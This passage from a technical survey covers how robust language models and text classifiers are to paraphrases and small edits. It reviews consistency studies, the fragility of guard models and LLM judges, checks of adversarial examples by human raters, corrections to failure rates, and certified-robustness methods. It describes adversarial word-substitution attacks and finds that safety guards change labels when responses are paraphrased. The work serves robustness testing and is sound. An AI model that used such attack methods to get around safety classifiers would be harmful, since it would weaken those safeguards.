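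Five annotators checked about 1,250 of the question pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA. Strict accuracy, however, depends on whole sets of rewordings. If the remaining 7.6% of GSM8K pairs were bad rewordings and fell at random, about half of the sets, at an average size of 8.44, would contain at least one (1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 0.49). A bad rewording doesn't always change the answer, and errors probably cluster in the harder questions, but some of GPT-4.1's drop from 94% to 70% may still come from bad rewordings. Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on also has a low strict accuracy on GSM8K, 71.1% compared with 93.6% on MATH-500, even though GSM8K is the easier benchmark.

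To test whether loose filtering explained their results, Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a second judge that also had to approve each rewording. Agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rates, in percent, changed as follows:

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini alone | Plus GPT-5.4-mini | Plus GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
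| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.7 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

They conclude that the instability is real, and the table supports this for the weaker models, where stricter filtering made little difference. But for the three strongest GPT models, keeping only the rewordings that GPT-5 approved removed between a quarter and a half of the mismatches. When a model makes fewer mistakes, bad rewordings account for a larger share of its apparent failures, so tests of strong models need the strictest filters.

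The newest of the 13 models date from spring 2025, and current models may well be more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower mismatch rates, and so did models that reasoned before answering. On TruthfulQA, reasoning cut Qwen3 8B's rate from 15.7% to 8.0%.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording is perfectly consistent. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measures consistency on multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and two rewordings, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, Choi calculates the standard deviation of the model's accuracy over the three wordings, and then averages over all n questions:

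XParaCon = −log₂( (1/n) Σ SDᵢ ).

Each extra point means the average standard deviation is half as large. On mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.16, a standard deviation of 0.028, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.92, a standard deviation of 0.26. Mistral 7B was more consistent than Llama, scoring 2.73, but answered only 34% of the questions correctly, compared with Llama's 74%.

Two design choices limit what we can conclude from the scores. Choi first had Llama 3.1 8B answer every wording with the options in eight different orders, and called a wording "perfectly correct" if Llama got all eight right. A question stayed in the benchmark only if one or two of its three wordings were perfectly correct, which was true of about a third of the questions. The benchmark therefore can't show how often rewording matters in general, and Llama's low score is partly a result of the selection. The second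 choice was to have Claude and Gemini write the rewordings with the correct answers provided, and then test both models on the benchmark.

Guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, show the same difficulty. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased the responses being checked, not the prompts, and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the label. Across six guard models, this happened for less than 1% of the responses a guard had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. The unsafe group may have been small, since several of its rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

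The filter was also weak because the same 4-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and judged them. Even the example that Pinneri and Louizos use to introduce the problem is a doubtful paraphrase. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both sentences decline to answer, but the second adds that the conversation is unsafe.

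Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. When they used the mean score as the target, label changes became rare, but accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell slightly because the guards had shifted towards labelling everything safe. A more cautious target reduced label changes without that loss. Consistency should therefore be reported together with accuracy.

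### Two checks with different outcomes

Two studies from 2026 carefully reworded prompts and reached results that seem to conflict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) studied prompts that instruct a model to grade another model's output. For each type of grading, Claude 3 Opus wrote four variants of an original prompt, and all five prompts were run on the same material with five models. The average similarity between variants, measured with an encoder, was 0.93, although only 38% of the words in a typical pair appeared in both. Three people rated how far each pair of prompts set the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100.

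When Subasic and colleagues ran the same prompt five times, the grades agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across different wordings, kappa dropped to 0.24 according to their main text, or 0.40 according to the average in their table of grading types. Rewording the prompt sometimes also changed which of the graded models came out best. Encoder similarity did not help predict which wordings would agree, as its correlation with agreement was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero.

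The rating was 76 out of 100, and some variants do differ in meaning. For example, one original asks whether a response is "understandable", and a variant asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a model that grades it differently under the two prompts may be right both times. But differences in meaning can't explain the whole drop, because ten people who graded material under the same reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80.

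In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present ProtectionBench, a set of 285 prompts about small emergencies. Each asks whether to attend first to a person or animal in little danger or to an object about to be damaged. To check whether the results depended on wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite every prompt once. Two other models then judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, used natural English and really changed the wording. A rewrite was excluded if either judge objected on any point. The judges accepted 262 rewrites, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they inspected.

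Four models answered the accepted rewrites, and the share of answers that put the person or animal first was:

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

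Every interval includes zero, so there was no reliable shift. But the intervals are wide enough that a 20-point drop for Jev would be compatible with the data. Li and colleagues claim robustness only to the rewrites they tested.

The stricter filter and the newer models may each account for part of the difference between the two studies, but the studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues compared average rates, which can stay level while individual answers change in both directions, as happened with Qwen3 1.7B. Subasic and colleagues compared grades item by item, though their averages were steady too. On three datasets with human grades, the original prompt's correlation with those grades was within about 0.02 of the best variant's.

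ProtectionBench could not easily have shown whether rewording changed individual answers, because the models' replies vary between runs of the same prompt. A tester who wants to detect such changes should also run the original prompt several times, as Subasic and colleagues did, and attribute to the wording only the disagreement beyond what those repeated runs produce.

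## Checking that the right answer is unchanged and fairly scored

Errors in a test can make a sound model look fragile. If the tester doesn't notice that variant A is invalid, the model's correct answer to it counts as a failure. If the model's reply to variant B includes "paracetamol" and the reference answer has "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, an exact-match scoring rule will mark the correct answer as a failure. Both errors can occur under any norm, and a tester can estimate how common they are by having people check a sample of the results.

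### How often word substitutions change the answer

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 short reviews. Some were originals. In the rest, one of nine attacks had replaced words until a classifier labelled a positive review negative, or the reverse.

Each participant first read five original and five altered reviews in mixed order, without seeing the two versions of any review side by side. They judged whether each review was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether a computer had altered it.

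| | Originals | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the review its original label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Readers thought a computer had altered it | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Readers gave 28.1% of the altered reviews a different label from the original one, but some of that is ordinary disagreement, since they also disagreed with the label of 11.2% of the originals. Suppose readers wrongly reject a share r of sound texts and catch every invalid one. If v is the true share of invalid texts, the share they reject is

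q = v + (1 − v)r, so v = (q − r) / (1 − r).

With q = 0.281 and r = 0.112, v is 0.19, so by this estimate about a fifth of the successful attacks changed the right answer.

Readers gave the original label to 87.5% of the reviews altered by an attack called IGA, but to only 55.4% of those altered by BAE or CLARE, which is close to chance. BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, and a word with the opposite meaning often fits just as well, such as "awful" in place of "amazing".

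The number of replaced words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label, even though some attacks replaced up to 40% of the words. Replacing more words did make the reviews more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. A stricter limit on replaced words can therefore make changes less noticeable without making the prompts more valid. Readers identified 45% of the replaced words in reviews they suspected, and 52% when they knew how many words to look for. All the texts were English reviews of at most 50 words, so the result may not hold for long prompts.

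Xu and colleagues also had people check the label, because their automatic measures did not. They sampled 50 altered reviews for each of three attacks at each of two settings, plus 50 unaltered reviews as a baseline. Annotators saw the original when they judged whether an altered review was a good paraphrase, but not when they judged its sentiment. A percentage based on 50 reviews can be off by as much as 14 points, so samples this small reveal only large differences between attacks.

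A translation has no label to preserve, so validity becomes a matter of degree. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, compare the damage to the source sentence with the damage to its translation. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source, from 0 to 1, and d the relative loss in translation quality. An attack succeeds if

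s + d > 1,

which means that the translation lost more than the source did. These are the results for one French-to-English model when each attack changed three words:

| Replacement | Source similarity, s | Loss in translation, d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| A word with a nearby embedding | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

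Replacing words freely did the most damage to the translation, but it damaged the source just as much, so the result is weak evidence of a fault in the model. Both s and d were computed with chrF, a measure of shared character sequences. For the French sentences, chrF correlated with human ratings at 0.59, higher than the two alternatives but well below 1. Because chrF compares characters, it would score "safe" and "unsafe" as similar. The sum of s and d is useful for comparing attacks, but it can't show whether an individual prompt is valid.

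### Wording the question for raters

Raters can reach different verdicts on the same pair of texts depending on the question they are asked. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that substitutes synonyms, and asked judges whether each altered text was "similar, ambiguous, or dissimilar" to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two texts similar because they differ by only a few words. They prefer to ask raters how strongly they agree, from 1 to 5, that the changes preserve the meaning, and they require an average of at least 4. TextFooler's examples averaged less than that.

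Even asking readers whether the meaning was preserved doesn't quite test validity, which depends on whether the correct answer is unchanged. A positive review, for example, can lose much of its content and still be positive. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the original label to 86.8% of the reviews altered by an attack called Kuleshov, but gave the attack only 2.09 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

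Altered texts can also get high similarity scores even when many of their labels no longer match the originals. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers gave altered texts from two datasets average similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.89 out of 1, but the labels they chose matched the original ones for only 77% and 84% of the texts. An average score and a percentage of matches aren't directly comparable, but the similarity scores alone would not have revealed the mismatched labels.

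For the drug prompt, careful raters would probably respond as follows:

| Question | A: "unsafe" | B: "Which medicines…" | C: "teh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How similar are the two texts? | Very | Not very | Very |
| Do they mean the same? | No | Nearly | Yes |
| Would a correct answer to one be a correct answer to the other? | No | Depends on how strict the tester is | Yes |

A robustness test needs the last question. The tester should also tell raters which differences between answers matter, for example that the order of the drugs doesn't matter but a missing drug does. If raters can work out the answer themselves, as with the sentiment of a review, showing them only the changed text is better because the original can't influence them. Few people could answer the drug question unaided, so raters need to see both prompts for that one.

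If the tester uses a scale, it helps to define every point on it. Michel and colleagues asked, "How would you rate the similarity between the meaning of these two sentences?" A score of 1 meant the same topic but a different meaning, and 4 meant essentially the same meaning with some unnatural expressions. A rater who follows those definitions can't give variant A a high score just because the variant and the original share most of their words.

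The rule for combining ratings also affects how many prompts count as valid. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, averaged five ratings on a scale from 1 to 4 and accepted texts that scored at least 2.5. If three raters choose "agree" (3) and two choose "disagree" (2), the average is 2.6 and the text passes. On the five-point scale of Morris and colleagues, the same opinions score 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, so the average is 3.2 and the text fails. Michel and colleagues used two raters and called in a third to decide when the two disagreed.

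Some control items show how reliable the raters are:

- Unaltered originals show how often raters disagree with the reference answer anyway.
- Pairs of identical texts show how often raters see a difference that isn't there. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) included such pairs, and suggests that raters find it harder to tell whether long texts are identical.
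- Pairs with a known verdict catch careless raters. Xu and colleagues put one on every page of ten questions. Some of these pairs should be reversals like variant A, because a rater who accepts everything would pass a check made only of identical pairs.

### Right answers that the scoring rule rejects

Evaluators often score multiple-choice benchmarks by log-likelihood, which means they ignore the model's written reply and count the option to which it assigns the highest probability as its answer. This can go wrong when the prompt asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B". The model is then most likely to begin with "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would choose. For open questions, a program usually extracts an answer from the reply and compares it with the reference. One common rule, which counts shared words, gives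 "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference is "50 years".

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, examined how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from such rules. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored the answers with the usual rules where available, and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference.

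The largest effect they highlight was for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 scores with that range can't have so small a standard deviation. The correct range may be 0.017.) Not every model gained as much, and Qwen2 7B was already fairly stable under the usual scoring.

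The apparent fragility of older models was also largely due to scoring. When the judge scored the answers, Llama 2 7B's standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. For the first version of Mistral 7B, the standard deviation fell from 0.039 to 0.010.

The scoring method also affected how consistently different templates ranked the models. The first two columns of figures below show the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that every template gave the same order. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

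| Benchmark | Usual scoring | LLM judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks at the top, both correlations cover the same four open models. Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations for judge scoring, such as 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, but those include three commercial models that they did not score by log-likelihood. Among the four open models alone, the rankings on GPQA Diamond still varied considerably.

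A tester doesn't always need an LLM judge. MATH's scoring program could already recognise different ways of writing the same expression, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

### Instability that remains under careful scoring

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy, but the last column of the table shows that individual answers were less stable. Even with people grading the answers, only 73% of the questions across the six benchmarks got the same verdict under all 12 templates. The other 27% were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. Steady averages hid these changes, as they did in the paraphrase tests.

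Wording may not account for all of the 27%, because the MATH templates also came with different worked examples and the graders of NarrativeQA often disagreed with one another. Still, Faghih and colleagues found that the verdict changed on up to 23% of questions, even though they required at least three of four judge models to agree on each grade. Better scoring therefore removes most of the apparent variation in averages, but researchers still need to test individual answers before making claims about them.

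An LLM judge's verdicts can also change when its own instructions are reworded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judge models the same items under two differently worded instructions. It also repeated an instruction unchanged to measure how often each judge disagreed with itself, and subtracted that noise. Rewording the instruction lowered agreement by about 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 points when they chose between two answers, such as yes and no. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar problem in a much smaller test, where two equivalent instructions led to the same majority verdict on only 7 or 8 of 10 questions, depending on the judge.

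Grading is probably more stable when the judge has a reference answer, which none of the tasks in *JudgeSense* provided. Hua and colleagues compared their judge with human graders and found a kappa of 0.92 overall, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The choice of judge can still matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation across templates of 0.020 when it graded its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded them. A tester should therefore use the same judge and instruction throughout, and grade some replies twice to measure the noise in the grading.

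Careful scoring can't correct for a prompt whose right answer has changed, because the judge still compares the reply with the original reference answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues made a related mistake in an earlier version of their benchmark, which they withdrew. One of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers, so judges that followed it correctly appeared inconsistent. The error raised every judge's measured disagreement. If one variant makes nearly every model fail, the tester should therefore reread that variant before blaming the models.

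### Correcting the failure rate

Herel and colleagues report a "real attack success rate", which counts an attack as successful only if human raters judge that the text kept its meaning. In their tests, up to 70% of apparent successes did not qualify. Prompt testers also have to correct for scoring errors.

Suppose a model answers 500 prompts correctly, and the tester then gives it one changed version of each. The scoring rule marks 100 of the new answers wrong, a failure rate of 20%. People check all 100 and find that 30 of the changed prompts are invalid. For 20 of the other 70, the model's answer was right but the rule rejected it. That leaves 50 real failures.

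Dividing 50 by 500 gives 10%, but this is too low, because the 30 invalid prompts tested nothing and should leave the total too. The 400 apparent passes can also contain errors. An invalid prompt may have passed because the model overlooked the change in meaning, or the rule may have accepted a wrong answer. Suppose a check of the passes finds 20 invalid prompts and, among the valid ones, 4 wrong answers:

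| Correction | Failures | Prompts counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | 20.0% |
| Remove 30 invalid prompts from the failures | 70 | 470 | 14.9% |
| Accept 20 right answers that the rule rejected | 50 | 470 | 10.6% |
| Remove 20 invalid prompts from the passes | 50 | 450 | 11.1% |
| Reject 4 wrong answers that the rule accepted | 54 | 450 | 12.0% |

The corrected rate is 12%, a little over half of the original figure. One case can have both faults. To avoid counting it twice, checkers should decide whether the prompt is valid before they read the model's reply, and then check the scoring only for valid prompts. They should also see failures and passes mixed together, so that they don't know which they are looking at.

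In a larger test, people can check a random sample. Suppose there are 10,000 changed prompts and 2,000 apparent failures, and people check 100 of those failures. They again find 30 invalid prompts and 20 scoring errors. For a share p found in a sample of n, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n ).

| Result of the check | Share in the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid prompt | 30% | 21% to 39% |
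| Scoring error | 20% | 12% to 28% |
| Real failure | 50% | 40% to 60% |

Therefore, about 800 to 1,200 of the 2,000 apparent failures are likely to be real. People would have to check about 385 failures to narrow the last interval to 5 percentage points either way.

The passes need their own sample, and it may have to be larger. If people check 100 of the 8,000 passes and find one wrong answer that the rule accepted, the best estimate is 80 missed failures. But the true share could be as high as about 5%, which would mean more than 400. (The formula above is unreliable for such rare errors, so this limit comes from an exact calculation.)

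A tester who compares models or attacks needs a separate sample for each. For example, BAE and IGA might both fool a classifier on 80% of texts. If the tester counted only the texts to which readers still gave the original label, using the rates in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, BAE's attack success rate would fall to 44% and IGA's to 70%.

These corrections are simplest when each original prompt has one changed version. If a program searches for failures and stops at the first one, and that failure is invalid, the program might still have found a valid one later. The tester should reject the invalid result and let the search continue, because only removing it could make the model look more robust than it is.

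## Searching the perturbation set: average, worst case and proof

Removing invalid prompts and scoring errors makes a failure rate accurate for the variants tested, but those are usually a tiny part of the perturbation set. If edits may use any of the 95 printable characters in basic English text, the drug question has about 8,000 variants within one edit and about 30 million within two. The tester must decide which variants to run and how to summarise the results.

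| Reading | What the tester does | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Draws variants at random and counts the failures | How often the model fails on changes like these |
| Worst case | Runs a program that hunts for a failing variant | A failure exists at this distance |
| Certified | Proves that no variant within a budget changes the output | No failure exists up to this distance |

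The average suits a claim about accidental typos. A claim about attackers needs one of the other two.

### The margin lies between a search and a proof

If a search finds a valid variant five edits away on which the model fails, the robustness margin is at most five. If a proof covers every variant within two edits, the margin is at least three, and it may be larger because the proof technique may be too weak to cover a third edit. A search therefore gives an upper bound on the margin and a proof gives a lower bound, which here put it between three and five.

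*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes such certificates as sound but not complete. If an input is certified, no variant within the budget changes the output, but an input that isn't certified may still be robust.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured both limits for small classifiers that sort news articles from the AG-News dataset by topic. Their certificate, LipsLev, gives the lower limit, and an attack called Charmer gives the upper one. For one character edit, they also ran the classifier on every variant, up to 85,686 per article. The table shows the share of articles that the classifier labels correctly throughout the budget, according to each method:

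| Method | Within 1 edit | Within 2 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate (LipsLev) | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Every variant | 62.07% | Too slow to run |
| Search (Charmer) | 62.20% | 46.47% |

At one edit, the search missed a failure for only about one article in a thousand, while the certified figure was 23 points below the true one. At two edits, the true figure could be anywhere between 14% and 46%.

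Searches do not always come so close. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) gave each attack ten minutes per text and counted a timeout as a failed attack. On the long articles of the SatNews dataset, every attempt by the Clare attack on their certified classifier timed out, so the classifier's accuracy under attack was 93.2%, the same as without an attack. Testers should report how many searches timed out, because a timed-out search gives little evidence about the model.

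The two limits apply to the same margin only if the search and the proof use the same model, norm and unit. An invalid variant found by a search doesn't limit the margin, but a certificate covers invalid variants too. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A classifier with a certified radius of one word must give all three the same label, so it is wrong about at least one.

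Variant A creates the same conflict for the drug question, so a small certified radius is not always a fault in the model.

### What random variants can show

If a model fails on a share f of the variants, the chance that n independent random variants all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 300 variants, this chance drops below 5% once f exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If 300 variants produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to set limits on an unknown proportion. The two-sided interval gives about 1.2%.

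The result does not measure the worst case. If exactly one of the 8,000 variants within one edit makes the model fail, the margin is one edit, but 300 random draws will miss that variant about 96% of the time.

The 1% limit also applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the variants. A limit obtained with random letters doesn't apply to slips to neighbouring keys. The draws must be independent too. Ten variants of each of 30 questions are not 300 independent draws from all possible questions, because variants of one question tend to pass or fail together.

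A model's replies can also vary between runs of the same prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a given prompt leads to a harmful reply. When harmful replies are rare, ordinary sampling usually finds none, which leaves a lower bound of zero. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful replies to get a higher lower bound that is still rigorous.

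In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) use sampling to estimate a radius. They add random noise to a sentence's embedding, turn the result back into text, and check whether a classifier still gives the original label. They then use binary search to approximate the largest amount of noise at which more than a set share of the new sentences, say 70%, keep the label.

The result is an estimate of average behaviour. Up to 30% of the sentences at that noise level may change the label, and much smaller perturbations could also change it. Binary search also assumes that the label changes more often as the noise grows, which need not be true. The corresponding assumption holds for the worst case, because any failure within three edits is also within five.

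### Randomised deletion

RS-Del and its successor CERT-ED can prove robustness to insertions, deletions and substitutions, although the method itself only deletes tokens. In the text experiments, a token is a word. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on texts with many tokens missing, so that it learns to cope with the gaps.
2. Make many copies of the input. In each copy, delete every token with probability p, independently of the others.
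3. Classify all the copies and take the most common label as the answer.
4. Classify a fresh batch of copies. From their votes, calculate a cautious lower limit μ₁ on the winning label's share and a cautious upper limit μ₂ on the runner-up's share.
5. Calculate how many edits it would take to overturn the lead.

To see how the last step works, suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. The chance that random deletion removes all r of them is pʳ, and in that case nothing distinguishes the altered text from the original. The attack can therefore change the result in at most a share 1 − pʳ of the copies. In the worst case, the winner loses that whole share and the runner-up gains it. The winner stays ahead as long as

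μ₁ − (1 − pʳ) > μ₂ + (1 − pʳ).

Solving for r gives the CERT-ED radius, which also holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions:

r = ⌊ log_p ( (2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2 ) ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

With a deletion rate of 0.9 and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the fraction is (2 + 0.05 − 0.95) / 2 = 0.55. Since log₀.₉ 0.55 is 5.67, the radius is 5 edits. As a check, 0.9⁵ is 0.59, so five edits can move at most 0.41 of the vote, which leaves the winner ahead by at least 0.54 to 0.46. A sixth edit could reverse the result. At a deletion rate of 0.8, the same votes give a radius of only 2.

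If the attacker can only insert tokens, the formula becomes

r = ⌊ log_p (1 + μ₂ − μ₁) ⌋,

which gives log₀.₉ 0.10 = 21.85, or 21 insertions. But the direction matters here. CERT-ED starts from the text that the classifier receives, which may already contain the attacker's insertions. The certificate guarantees that the original text, with up to 21 fewer tokens, would get the same label.

A robustness test usually starts from the clean prompt and perturbs it. With the same votes on the clean prompt, the radius is 21 for deletions and ⌊log₀.₉ (1/1.9)⌋ = 6 for insertions. Deletions do less harm because every copy of the shortened prompt is also a possible copy of the full one, and 95% of the full prompt's copies had the winning label. Inserted tokens produce copies that were never part of the vote.

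The deletion rate also caps the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the radius for mixed edits can't exceed 3 at a rate of 0.8, 6 at 0.9 or 13 at 0.95. A higher rate raises the cap but leaves the classifier less text to work with. Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on five datasets, using 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the radius, at 95% confidence:

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius, words |
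|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The spam and LUN classifiers reached the cap for their deletion rate. The film reviews are about as long as the spam messages but have a much smaller radius, probably because a single word can decide whether a review is positive.

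The method suits long texts. The drug question has eight words, so at a deletion rate of 90% a copy would keep less than one word on average, and 43% of the copies would be empty. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on text length. If a text of average length, say 230 words, has a rate of 90%, one of 460 words gets 95%, so both keep about 23 words. This increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, with at most a small loss of accuracy. Varying the rate does little for short texts, whose rate stays at a fixed minimum.

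Certificates of this kind need thousands of model runs per input. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute that needs fewer. They run the full certificate on a calibration sample and use the results to set a threshold for the model's confidence on one noisy copy of an input. A new input then needs one run to check its confidence against the threshold, plus 50 to choose the label.

The guarantee is weaker because it covers the average over many inputs. At most 5% of all inputs should be falsely approved, meaning approved even though an attacker has changed their label. In a test on AG-News with up to four insertions, the full certificate approved 38.8% of inputs and the substitute approved 10.3%. False approvals made up 3.7% of all inputs, which is within the limit but more than a third of the inputs the substitute approved.

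### Lipschitz constants and intervals

LipsLev needs no votes. It uses the classifier's weights to limit how much an edit can change the scores. Let g(x) be the lead of the top label's score over another label's. If one edit can never change this lead by more than G, the top label stays ahead of the other for at least

⌊ g(x) / G ⌋

edits. Mathematicians call G a Lipschitz constant. With a lead of 2.4 and a constant of 1, for example, the radius is 2. The tester repeats the calculation for every other label and keeps the smallest result.

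To find G, Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate how much each layer can amplify a difference and multiply the results. Levenshtein distance compares sequences of characters, but the inner layers produce sequences of vectors, so they need a version of edit distance for vectors. In the version they use, inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and a substitution costs the distance between the old vector and the new one. For two labels y and z, this gives

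G = ‖w_y − w_z‖ · M(K₁) ⋯ M(K_l) · M(E).

M(E) is the largest change that one edit can make to the embeddings, each M(K) bounds how much one layer can amplify a change, and w_y and w_z are the weights that produce the two labels' scores.

In an ordinary classifier, G is too large to be useful. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, ordinary training produced an accuracy of 87.2% and a G of 129, and the method certified nothing. When the researchers divided each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which kept G at or below 1, accuracy fell to 66.6% and the certificate covered 7.2% of the sentences at distance 1.

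The AG-News classifier in the earlier table was right on only 74.8% of unaltered articles. But LipsLev's proof is deterministic, and it took about a hundredth of a second per article, compared with 29 seconds for running every variant at distance 1. Like randomised deletion, LipsLev works better on longer texts.

Interval bound propagation tracks ranges of possible values through the model. Suppose the embedding of "safe" is (2, 6) and that of "harmless" is (5, 7). To cover both words, the method lets the first number range from 2 to 5 and the second from 6 to 7. If the next layer subtracts the second number from the first, the result must lie between 2 − 7 = −5 and 5 − 6 = −1. The two words themselves give −4 and −2, so the range is already wider than necessary. The proof succeeds if the correct label's score is higher than every other label's for all values the final ranges allow.

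Each range belongs to one position in the text, so the length has to stay fixed. An insertion would move every later word into a position with the wrong range. The method also needs small sets of synonyms. If any word could replace any other, the range at every position would have to cover the whole vocabulary. The ranges would then include every sentence of the same length, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label.

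Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the method to insertions and deletions by applying it later in the model, after a layer that combines all the positions. This requires running the first layers on every variant. On AG-News, the adapted method took longer than checking every variant directly, and it certified only 29.1% of articles at distance 1.

### What researchers can certify for large language models

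The certificates described so far cover only classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and not large language models that write free text. LipsLev does not even extend to classifiers built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, because a transformer's tokenizer groups characters before the first layer and its standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, still describes LipsLev as a first step for text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that forcing a small constant on a transformer would prevent the sharp attention it needs for many tasks.

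Running every variant is a proof that works for any model, provided the model's settings remove all randomness. A tester can do this for the 8,000 variants of the drug question within one edit, or for a written list of permitted layouts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* notes that a sound method without access to a model's internals can't do much better in the worst case, since the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Randomised deletion avoids this limit because it replaces the original model with a vote, which mathematically limits how much an edit can matter.

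*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to generated text by adding a classifier that sorts the model's outputs into a few classes. For the drug question, the classes could be "names the right drugs" and "does not". The certificate would then cover the class, which is usually what a tester wants, but not the exact wording. Smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, according to the paper, which is a serious obstacle.

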